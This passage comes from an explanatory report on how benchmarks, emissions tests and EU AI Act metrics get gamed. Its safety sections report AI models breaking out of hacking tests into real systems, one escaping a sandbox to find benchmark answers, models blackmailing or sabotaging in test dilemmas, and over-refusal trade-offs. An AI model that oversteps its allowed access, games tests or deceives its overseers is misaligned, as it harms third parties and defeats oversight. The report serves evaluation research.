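Two further experiments support the explanation. With practice alone, older models scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than unpractised copies, a gain similar to newer models' lead. The team also rewrote two other benchmarks, on which newer models had no advantage, as multiple-choice questions like those in MMLU. Newer models then outperformed older ones, although the subject matter was the same. Practice with multiple-choice questions could explain this change, which memorised answers are unlikely to explain.

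A company that plans to use a model without further training may not care whether its score came from practice or better design. The difference matters more to someone who wants to know how fast the technology is improving, or who plans to train the model further for their own task. The study covers models from 2024 or earlier with up to 70 billion parameters, so it cannot show how much of the progress since then came from practice.

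### What developers have said about their methods

Studies so far mostly infer developers' practices from how their models behave, but developers have also described some of these practices themselves. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues chose November 2023 as their dividing line because developers began to mention such practices in technical reports at about that time. They report that Google, writing about Gemma, and Meta, writing about Llama 3, describe choosing the mixture of training data through extensive experiments scored on benchmarks. Stability AI rewrote some of the training data for StableLM 2 to look more like question-answering tasks.

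Singh and colleagues, some of whom build models at Cohere, describe a similar influence at the end of development, when a company typically has several finished versions of a model that are good at different things. A clear lead on a leaderboard like the Arena can decide which version the company releases.

These accounts are good evidence that benchmark scores guided what developers trained on and released. They do not show what the developers would otherwise have done, or whether other work suffered. In the multitask model, a stronger reward for scores reduces unmeasured work only if that work competes with improving scores for the same resources. Testing this would require records of how a company divided its staff and computers before and after a benchmark became important, and none of these studies has them.

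### New ImageNet pictures, almost the same ranking

The best-known test of whether years of competition make a benchmark less reliable comes from image recognition. For almost a decade, researchers had competed to identify the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and had tuned their systems on the same test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test of 10,000 images. They took photographs from the same website as the original test and from a similar period, and gave the people who checked the labels the same instructions. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test than on the original.

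| System | Original test | New test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

This is a less clear case of Goodhart's law than it first appears. The systems finished in almost the same order on both tests, and the improvement from AlexNet to PNASNet was slightly larger on the new images (28.2 points) than on the old ones (26.4). Across all the systems, each extra point on the original test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one.

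Recht and colleagues concluded that scores dropped because the new images were a little harder. They could almost exactly reproduce the original scores by choosing only the easiest of the new images. Chance could account for only about one point either way with 10,000 images. If researchers had tuned their systems too closely to the old images, the later systems should have lost the most, because they came after more years of tuning, but they lost slightly less.

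These results are strong evidence that a decade of competition on one public test produced real progress, though the scores depended heavily on how people picked the images. The results don't rule out a small amount of overfitting that affected every system equally.

### Why a ranking can outlast the scores

Scores can drop on a new test simply because fewer of its images are easy. Suppose half the images in a test are so easy that every system gets them right. On the rest, system A is right 60% of the time and system B 50%, so they score 80% and 75%. If only 30% of the images in a new test are easy, and both systems do as well as before on the rest, A scores 72% and B 65%. Both scores drop, but A's lead grows from 5 percentage points to 7.

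Real systems tend to find the same images easy or hard. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, by Mania, Miller and colleagues, compared 66 ImageNet systems in pairs. On average, both systems in a pair were right or both were wrong on 85% of images. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the figure would have been 62%. This similarity limits overfitting to the test, because 66 similar systems have far fewer chances of a lucky score than 66 unrelated ones. The test also had 50,000 images, enough for researchers to evaluate more than 250,000 systems chosen in advance and still be 95% sure that every score was within one percentage point of the system's true accuracy.

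Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who co-wrote that study and the one on training on the test task, concludes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks. He cites an experiment with ImageNot, a dataset that researchers matched to ImageNet in size but otherwise made as different as they could. When they trained the main systems of the ImageNet era from scratch on ImageNot, the systems ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

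Hardt does not expect language models to be as predictable as ImageNet models. ImageNet researchers mostly used the same training images, but nobody outside a company knows how much it has trained its language model for a test. He compares this to an exam in which a weaker student has crammed and a better one has not. Giving every model the same extra training before the test can correct for this, but only if the evaluator is able to train them.

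Many language benchmarks combine scores from different tasks into one ranking. Hardt notes that adding a few weak models to some of these benchmarks can reorder the strongest ones. This can happen when the overall ranking depends on a model's position in each task. Suppose A beats B by one place in two tasks and B beats A by one place in a third, so A leads overall. If two weak models join and both rank between B and A in the third task, B beats A by three places there and takes the lead, although neither A nor B has changed.

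### The Ladder, a defence against repeated testing

ImageNet researchers mostly used the test to see whether a new idea had worked. Someone trying to exploit a leaderboard can do more damage, as Blum and Hardt (2015) showed in *The Ladder*. Suppose a competition has 4,000 hidden answers, each yes or no. A participant submits many lists of random guesses, and by luck about half of them score above 50%. The participant keeps those lists and, for each question, takes the answer that most of them give. The combined list scores well above 50% on the leaderboard but does no better than chance on other questions. Quadrupling the number of submissions roughly doubles the false gain.

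The proposed remedy is a leaderboard that reveals less information. It publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of one point and a best score of 80%, a submission that gets 80.6% still appears as 80%. A submission that gets 82% appears as 82%, and the next has to beat 83%. A score can rise by at least a point only about 100 times, so the participant gets little useful information however many times they submit. The maximum error grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

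The margin can be hard to choose, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically to one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the old best. In the earlier example of two models that disagreed on 30 of 198 questions, the margin would be 2.8 points, and the 3-point lead would narrowly exceed it.

This version barely changed the rankings when it was tested on 1,785 real submissions to a competition on the website Kaggle. That competition had little overfitting, so the result shows that the method does little harm to an honest contest. The evidence that it resists cheating comes from the paper's simulated attack and proofs.

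*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that a participant with several accounts can get around the method unless the test grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The method also needs a lot of data, since halving the maximum error it guarantees takes about eight times as many questions. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) reduced that to between five and six times by adding randomness.

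The Ladder also does not remove the ordinary luck involved in picking the best of 27. Only a fresh test of the winner can do that. Nor does it protect against contamination or practice, because both happen before the model reaches the leaderboard.

Blum and Hardt also suggest that their method helps explain why ordinary competition often does so little damage. Researchers who check only whether a new system clearly beats their previous best, and ignore smaller differences, already follow much the same rule.

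### Do government tests have the same effect?

The evidence on general-purpose models in these studies comes from a commercial leaderboard and from public benchmarks that companies and academics created. None shows that a test run by a national body such as NIST changed what the developers of these models worked on. AITE opened only in July 2026, with results for a single model, so it has had little time to have such an effect.

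Developers may have less incentive to optimise for AITE than for the Arena. They can decline to take part in AITE, and skill at reading charge stability diagrams attracts far fewer customers than a high place on the Arena. But a result issued under a government's name could influence public-sector buyers.

Researchers could look for an effect using difference in differences, one of the methods Lane listed for evaluating written standards. They would compare how much models improve at reading quantum dot images with how much they improve at reading similar scientific images that NIST does not test. NIST could make this possible by collecting data on some tasks now and announcing those tasks later.

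## What happens when a measured quantity becomes a legal requirement

AI developers can decline to enter NIST's evaluation, but companies that make shop scales must comply with European law, which limits a scale's error and requires a check before it goes on sale. *The European Artificial Intelligence Act and Legal Metrology* (Thiel, 2025) cites an estimate that the EU's two directives on measuring instruments apply to 345 million instruments sold each year, including gas, water and electricity meters.

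A measurement usually gains legal force in steps. A law names a quantity, such as a weighing scale's error, and a written standard sets out how to measure it. A manufacturer whose product passes may then sell it throughout the EU, and inspectors check products already on the market.

When a measured quantity becomes a legal requirement, the manufacturer has a strong reason to care about it exactly as the standard defines it. This does little harm with a scale, since a kilogram of apples weighs the same in a laboratory and in a shop. A car's fuel use depends much more on the conditions, and researchers have more than twenty years of figures on the gap between European cars' official emissions and their emissions on the road.

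### How Europe tested cars

The EU adopted limits on carbon dioxide (CO2) from new cars in 2009. Each manufacturer has to keep the average emissions of the cars it sells below a target, or pay €95 per car for every gram per kilometre above it. A company that sold a million cars and exceeded its target by one gram per kilometre would owe €95 million. The limits apply to emissions in a laboratory test, which each model takes before it goes on sale (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026, *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*).

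Until 2017, the EU tested emissions from new car models using the New European Driving Cycle. A driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds for about 20 minutes with the car's wheels on rollers, while instruments analysed the exhaust. The car covered 11 km at an average of 34 km/h, accelerated gently and stood still for almost a quarter of the time. A fixed pattern makes results repeatable, but it also lets manufacturers know in advance exactly how the car will be driven in the test.

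Díaz and her co-authors work for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation that compares official figures with emissions on the road. Its longest series uses Spritmonitor.de, a German website where drivers record their fuel and mileage. The gap is the percentage by which road emissions exceed the official figure. A car with an official figure of 100 g/km that emits 137 g/km on the road has a gap of 37%.

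The average gap between official and on-road emissions was 4% for cars registered in 2001 and about 37% for those registered in 2016. Between 2009 and 2020, official emissions under the old test fell by 26%, but emissions on the road fell by only 12%.

An unrealistic test would explain a large gap, but not why the gap grew so much while the test stayed nearly the same. Drivers may have changed their habits, for instance by using air conditioning more, but this is unlikely to account for 33 percentage points. More plausibly, manufacturers concentrated on savings that counted in the test. A system that switches the engine off when the car stops saves a lot of fuel in a test where the car is stationary for so much of the time, but much less on a motorway.

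### Legal tuning and Volkswagen's fraud

The old rules let manufacturers run the test at any temperature between 20 and 30 °C, and a warm engine uses less fuel. Manufacturers could also start with a fully charged battery, so the engine spent less energy recharging it. Neither choice was dishonest, because the rules defined the measurand so loosely that the same car could have several valid fuel consumption figures. Manufacturers could choose the test conditions that gave the lowest one.

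In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. The software kept the pollution controls fully on only during tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017.

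In a study that the ICCT commissioned, researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment on board. This scandal and the CO2 gap involve different gases and mostly different behaviour, though some people treat them as the same thing.

One way to separate tuning from fraud is to compare a car's laboratory emissions with what it would emit if driven the same way outdoors, at the same speeds and temperature and with the same battery charge. A car that its maker had only tuned to the test would emit about the same amount, but Volkswagen's cars would emit more once their software registered that the steering wheel was turning. This was an adversarial failure in the earlier classification of proxy failures.

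The two problems also need different remedies. Regulators can catch cheating software by testing cars in ways the manufacturer cannot predict, but they have to change the rules if the manufacturer has followed them.

From September 2017, Europe required new car models to pass a road test that limits nitrogen oxides and fine particles, measured with portable instruments. At first, cars could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides during the road test. The test sets no limit for CO2, so it could not close the gap between CO2 emissions in the laboratory and on the road.

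For CO2, the EU introduced a new laboratory test, the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure. It lasts 30 minutes, covers 23 km and includes faster driving and harder acceleration. It fixes the test temperature at 23 °C and corrects the result to 14 °C, closer to typical European weather. According to the European Commission, national authorities must also check official CO2 values by testing cars already in use.

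### Did the new test close the gap?

The table uses Díaz and colleagues' figures for petrol and diesel cars, including hybrids that drivers cannot plug in.

| Year of registration | Laboratory test | Source of road data | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old | Drivers' records | 4% |
| 2016 | Old | Drivers' records | about 37% |
| 2018 | Old | Drivers' records | 30% |
| 2018 | New | Drivers' records | about 8% |
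| 2023 | New | Drivers' records | 12% |
| 2021 | New | On-board meters | 18% |
| 2023 | New | On-board meters | 19% |

The new test immediately removed most of the gap, but some of it has since come back. According to drivers' records, the gap grew by less than one percentage point a year between 2018 and 2023, compared with more than two under the old test. It seems to have levelled off in 2024.

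The EU has required fuel meters in new cars since 2021. Data from about eight million of these cars show a larger gap between official and real-world fuel consumption than Spritmonitor.de data do, probably because Spritmonitor.de users mostly own their cars. Company cars make up around 60% of new registrations and tend to have a larger gap.

Other estimates differ by a few points. ICCT (2024) put the gap for 2022 cars at 14.1%, whereas the new report gives 11% to 12% from the same website. Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions* reported the Commission's own first figures for 2021 cars as 23.7% for petrol and 18.1% for diesel. A rise from 18% to 19% is therefore weak evidence that the gap is growing again, but the gap never closed in any of the sources.

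Official emissions figures can rank two cars in the wrong order, because the gap between laboratory and road emissions varies by manufacturer. Between 2021 and 2023 the average gap was 9% for Toyota and 26% for Fiat. With those gaps, a Fiat rated at 115 g/km would emit about 145 on the road, while a Toyota rated at 120 would emit about 131. Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds* quotes the European carmakers' association's reasonable argument that the tests exist mainly so that customers can compare cars, and that everyone knows real driving is different. Such comparisons would work if every car had the same gap.

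### The special case of plug-in hybrids

The gap is far larger for plug-in hybrids, which can run on a battery or on fuel. Their road emissions averaged 265% above the official value for cars registered in 2021 and 401% above it, or about five times the official value, for cars registered in 2023. The 2023 figure is less certain because meter data were available for only 16% of that year's plug-in hybrids.

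Díaz and colleagues attribute the discrepancy mainly to the share of driving assumed in the test procedure to be on battery power. Suppose a car emits nothing on its battery and 150 g/km on its engine. If the assumed share is 80%, the official figure is 30 g/km. If drivers actually use the battery for only 30% of their driving, the car emits 105 g/km, which is 250% more.

The assumed share depends on the car's electric range. If the manufacturer fits a larger battery and the assumed share rises to 90%, the official figure halves to 15 g/km. If people still do 30% of their driving on the battery, road emissions remain at 105 g/km and the gap grows to 600%. The manufacturer has not broken any rules. A laboratory can measure what the car emits in each mode, but not how often its owner will plug it in.

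This matters for the climate because official averages include plug-in hybrids. Excluding fully electric cars, official emissions fell by 16% between 2018 and 2023, but emissions on the road fell by only 1%.

The EU revised the assumed shares in 2025 and plans another revision in 2027. But according to newmobility.news' *ICCT* (2026), a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections. Díaz and colleagues propose tightening a manufacturer's later targets if its gap grows, so that a wider gap no longer helps it comply.

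In *Real-world Fuel Consumption and Potential Future Regulation of Plug-In Hybrid Electric Vehicles*, Plötz and Gnann (2025) point out that regulators could instead use the on-board data directly. That would make the measure much harder to tune for, but it would hold manufacturers responsible for how their customers drive.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those used for recruitment or migration decisions, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Providers must also state each system's accuracy, and the metric used to measure it, in the instructions for use.

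The EU AI Act sets no figure for accuracy and no method for measuring it. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with organisations such as metrology and benchmarking authorities. This gives metrology institutes like PTB and LNE a chance to contribute, but the duty is weak because no one has to deliver a method by a particular date.

The car rules specify grams of CO2 per kilometre on a set test cycle. "Accuracy" is much less definite. For software that ranks job applicants, it could mean agreement with recruiters' past decisions or success in predicting who will do well in the job. A tool could agree with recruiters almost perfectly and still predict job performance badly, especially if the recruiters were biased.

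The Act leaves such details largely to written standards. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels: binding obligations stated in general terms, standards and similar texts that apply those obligations to particular technologies, and the tests that developers run on a system.

The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard, reviews the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the European Ombudsman. This makes it a harmonised standard, which has legal effect. Companies don't have to follow it, but those that do benefit from a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities presume their systems meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. The presumption extends only to those requirements, according to the Commission's request to the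 standards bodies. A company that uses its own method has to show that it meets the requirements.

The presumption is valuable, so companies will probably aim for whatever the accuracy standard specifies. If providers can choose their own test data, they can pick data on which their systems do well, much as a carmaker could pick a warm laboratory. If everyone has to use the same public data, buyers can compare systems, but providers can train their systems to do well on that data. Sequestered data would reduce both problems, though someone would have to collect it for every kind of high-risk system under the Act.

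### The missing accuracy standard

The standards are late. In October 2025 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC allowed drafts to skip the final vote if national members had already approved them in the public consultation, according to ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a trade union publication. They also asked for small groups of experts to finish the drafts.

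The first standard to support the Act appeared in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a quality management standard, which covers how a provider organises and controls its work. It has been a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A recruitment company that follows the standard may be well run, but compliance does not show how often its software misjudges applicants.

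Work on accuracy is much further behind. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), a page from Serbia's standards body, lists a draft called "Accuracy and robustness" that was open for comment until 6 January 2026. The July list in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, gives that draft's document number to a standard on transparency and includes no general standard for accuracy or robustness.

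A separate project on accuracy began on 4 August, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from the German standards body DIN. The committee has apparently split the earlier draft, which would leave robustness to another document. The accuracy standard will contain requirements and guidance for AI systems in any sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Because its scope is so broad, the standard is unlikely to prescribe different tests for recruitment software and medical devices.

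A narrower draft standard, on how to evaluate the accuracy of computer vision systems, has made more progress and had completed its public consultation by July. This fits the experience of NIST and NPL, since it is easier to agree on how to test image recognition than on how to test "accuracy" in general.

The EU has meanwhile delayed the requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* gives the late standards as one reason, along with delays in setting up national bodies to supervise and assess AI systems. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months longer than before, and systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains.

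The delay is understandable, because companies would otherwise have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy means. But job applicants and migrants have to wait longer for the law's protection. A committee can also influence when a law takes effect by falling behind on a technical document.

### Counting the operations used in training

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication). The provider then has to notify the Commission, test the model, reduce any serious risks it finds and report serious incidents.

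For an ordinary language model, a common approximation is:

$$\text{training operations} \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would take 1.02 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

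Legislators chose training compute because models trained with more of it had generally been more capable. The EU AI Act's preamble calls it one of the relevant approximations of capability at the time. Developers can also calculate it before training starts, without any test questions. When negotiators settled the text in December 2023, outside estimates put only a few models, such as GPT-4, above the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The exact figure is a convention, like the 20 °C reference temperature for measuring length, since nothing special happens to a model at that point, and the Act allows the Commission to change it.

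Compute is a much better-defined quantity than accuracy, but its connection to risk is indirect and has weakened. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a developer could match the abilities of a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using an eighth as many. The new model would be well under the threshold.

Work after the main stage of training makes the total less informative. Under the preamble, the total includes fine-tuning and the creation of synthetic training data, but not the computing a model does once people are using it. If a model solves a certain kind of problem in 20% of attempts, and a program can recognise a correct solution, ten independent attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. More time to reason or better tools can also make a model more capable. None of this adds to the training total.

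Developers near the threshold could avoid the rule by training on slightly less text. In the earlier example, cutting the training text from 17 trillion tokens to 16.5 trillion would bring the model below the threshold and hardly affect its abilities. A company that trains far above the threshold would have to give up much more, so the rule is unlikely to hold back the largest models.

It is hard to tell whether any developer has limited its training compute to stay below the legal threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A cluster of models just below the threshold would be a sign, but leading companies seldom publish their training compute, and outside estimates are often too rough to distinguish 9 × 10²⁴ from 11 × 10²⁴.

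Defenders of the threshold can reply that it only helps the Commission decide which models to examine first. A provider whose model is above the threshold may argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as benchmark results or the number of users. The threshold is also easy to apply, and raising or lowering it would reduce one kind of error but increase another, as with the police match threshold.

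This is a good defence as long as the Commission uses its power to designate models below the threshold. Otherwise, the threshold alone determines which models have the additional duties, and a capable model trained efficiently would escape them.

### When the government is the buyer

A government can also give force to a measurement through its decisions about what to buy. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the US government's purchasing, evaluate AI. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*, the agreement supports USAi, a platform where federal employees can try out models from different companies. GSA says agencies can do this before they decide what to buy.

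MeriTalk's *GSA, NIST Launch AI Evaluation Standards Partnership* reports that CAISI will choose benchmarks, interpret the results and run hands-on tests. According to ExecutiveGov, CAISI will also write guidelines for assessing systems before they are used and provide tools to measure their performance afterwards.

This is not a legal requirement like the European car test, and companies can still sell other customers a model that does badly. But if agencies began to require a particular benchmark score, companies that wanted federal contracts would have a strong reason to raise their models' scores.

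CAISI's hands-on tests should be harder to prepare for than a published benchmark, especially if agencies use their own documents and tasks. Measurements taken after purchase may be even more useful. Like the fuel meters in European cars, they could show whether a system performs as well in daily use as it did in the test, if agencies collect the results consistently and compare them with the original scores.

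## Safety risks that measured scores leave out

A law or contract can limit only what people know how to measure. An AI model may be dangerous in a way that nobody has written a test for. Even when a test exists, its score may mostly reflect something else, such as how capable the model is. The model may also behave differently during a test than in use.

### Break-ins that a hacking score did not count

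Evaluators often test hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice computer and find a piece of secret text called the flag. In September 2026 Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during such exercises. An outside company had built the exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left internet access on.

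In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

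A score that counts the flags a model captures does not go down when the model breaks out of its test environment, and breaking out can even raise it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

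Anthropic also audits its models for unwanted behaviour before release, but these audits gave no warning of anything this serious. The company had never tested a hacking exercise that showed signs of being both real and simulated and had no solution within the permitted systems. It had also not closely tracked what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify carrying on. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real.

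After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated exercise with these features and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, because in the exercise an automated auditor tried to provoke harmful behaviour.

Anthropic's first review covered about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found six runs with break-ins, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 records would have had a 4% chance of including one. The comparison is rough, since the records came from several models, but it suggests that harmful behaviour was common under rare conditions. Repeating the old tests more often would hardly have helped, because someone first had to think of those conditions.

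### Choosing the version people preferred

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. It trained one on tasks that it had deliberately made impossible, and rewarded the model only if it accepted failure and left the obstacle alone. The other version did not have this training, and was also penalised for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version did slightly worse on the company's alignment tests, which measure behaviour its developers do not want, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

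In a later experiment, Anthropic took a copy of the model from midway through training and gave it a broader set of such tasks. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, this copy averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The company is now reasonably confident that leaving out the tasks was a mistake, and thinks it probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually bad behaviour.

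The decision resembles the one in the multitask model, where a developer neglects safety work whose benefits nobody can see. Companies rarely describe such decisions in public, so this account is useful evidence. But safety was competing with usability as employees judged it, so the case does not show that a published benchmark crowded out safety work.

### Safety benchmarks that track general ability

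Some safety tests mostly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability tests, including MMLU and GSM8K. They combined these into one capability score per model, using the weighted sum that best separated the models. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the ability scores. They then correlated the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer result.

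| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, questions with enough information | Answering correctly without stereotypes | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
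| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| BBQ, questions without enough information | Not filling the gap with a stereotype | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. By this measure, ETHICS and TruthfulQA were as closely tied to general ability as a typical ability test. Ren and colleagues found the same problem in about half of the safety benchmarks. A developer can raise such a score just by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing.

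BBQ shows how easily this can happen. It includes questions with enough information to answer them as a check on the ambiguous ones, such as the earlier example about who is strong. Ren and colleagues complain that developers, including Google DeepMind, nevertheless reported results on the check questions as a measure of safety. Desai and colleagues' findings on BBQ suggest that the problem persisted in 2026.

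The choice of formula can have a similar effect. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence. Researchers often use the Brier score, an average squared error much like the score in NIST's quantum dot test. For a model that always states the same confidence, it works out as:

$$\text{Brier score} = (\text{accuracy} - \text{confidence})^2 + \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{accuracy})$$

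The Brier score, where lower is better, combines calibration error with a second term that depends on accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but scores 0.24 because of the second term. A model that is right 90% of the time and states 80% confidence gets a much better score of 0.10, although it is miscalibrated. In Ren and colleagues' comparison of language models, the Brier score had a correlation of about 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure based only on calibration error.

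A safety benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, because people benefit when a model repeats fewer misconceptions, whatever the reason. But its scores don't show whether the developer's safety work achieved anything beyond what greater capability would have achieved anyway. The negative correlations deserve more attention, because they point to risks that grow with capability unless a developer works against them. As in Desai and colleagues' study, the models differed greatly in size, so the correlations may be weaker among today's leading models.

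### Refusing harmful requests and harmless ones

Another common safety measure is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. A model that refused everything would score 100%. Training can push a model toward refusing everything if the model learns to react to words instead of intentions. After training on many examples of refused questions about killing and poison, a model may also refuse to explain how to kill a frozen program or which houseplants poison cats.

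Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. Model A refuses 90% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 99% and 10%. Out of a million requests, B refuses 90 more harmful ones than A, but also about 90,000 more harmless ones. That might be worthwhile for questions about biological weapons, where one answer could do enormous damage, but it would not be for most other subjects. A buyer needs both error rates, as with false matches in face recognition.

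Anthropic ran the filters that normally block cyberattacks in its released models on the records of three of the break-ins, and they would have stopped all three. But the filters reacted to the instructions for the exercise, before the model had attacked anyone, so they would presumably have stopped a legitimate exercise too. Anthropic leaves them off during cybersecurity tests because they flag so much.

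A second filter, which judges each action separately, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's. It would have blocked only 7% of an internal research model's actions in the third incident, perhaps because those actions looked much like an ordinary exercise, which the filter's instructions allow.

Many requests are also hard to classify as harmful or harmless. The DualChem questions described earlier had both legitimate and dangerous uses, so a refusal rate on them depends on someone's judgement of which answers do more harm than good.

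### Training on cases like the test

A developer can also improve a safety score without making the model much safer in other situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic with fictional dilemmas in which an AI model can achieve its goal only by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically in 22% of cases. The team then gave copies of the model different kinds of extra training.

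| Extra training | Failures on the dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that avoid wrongdoing | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that also reason about ethics | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much text | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

The last two methods did equally well on this test, but their results differed in Anthropic's automated audit, which looks for many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit. The model trained to give advice had the best overall result, although it needed only about a twenty-eighth as much text.

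Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on similar dilemmas and almost stopped blackmailing people in the test. But in situations very different from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues consider training directly on the test risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

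Sequestered data would not prevent this, because Claude could write tens of thousands of similar dilemmas from the general form of the test.

Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked better because it taught the model why some actions are wrong. One experiment supports this. Before training, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the principles Anthropic wants its models to follow. When the team skipped this step, the failure rate was 19% instead of 1%.

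The results come from one company, mostly its smaller models, and the audit covers only a limited set of failures. Anthropic had applied these methods to every production model from Opus 4.5 onwards by the time Kutasov and colleagues wrote, yet the break-ins of 2026 still happened. The evidence supports broader training more than training on the test, but a good audit result is far from proof of safety.

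### A hacking score that went down on purpose

Moonshot appears to have changed the product itself with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model is open-weight, so people can download and run it themselves, and Moonshot cannot recall it if they misuse it. The company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data to limit this risk.

Constantin reports that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released version solved 81%. Failures therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, which makes the released version somewhat less useful to an attacker who depends on it.

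Removing the material reversed only about a sixth of the gain in hacking ability that K3.1 Pro would otherwise have made over the previous model, Kimi K3, which had solved 33.3%. Someone with enough skill and computing power could also try to train the knowledge back in.

Moonshot reported one test of its own design, so the evidence is not fully comparable with that in *Teaching Claude Why*. A different hacking test would show whether the model became worse at attacks in general or mainly at the tasks Moonshot chose. There is some reason to expect a general effect, because the company removed knowledge from the model instead of training it to fail particular tasks.

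### When a model behaves differently in a test

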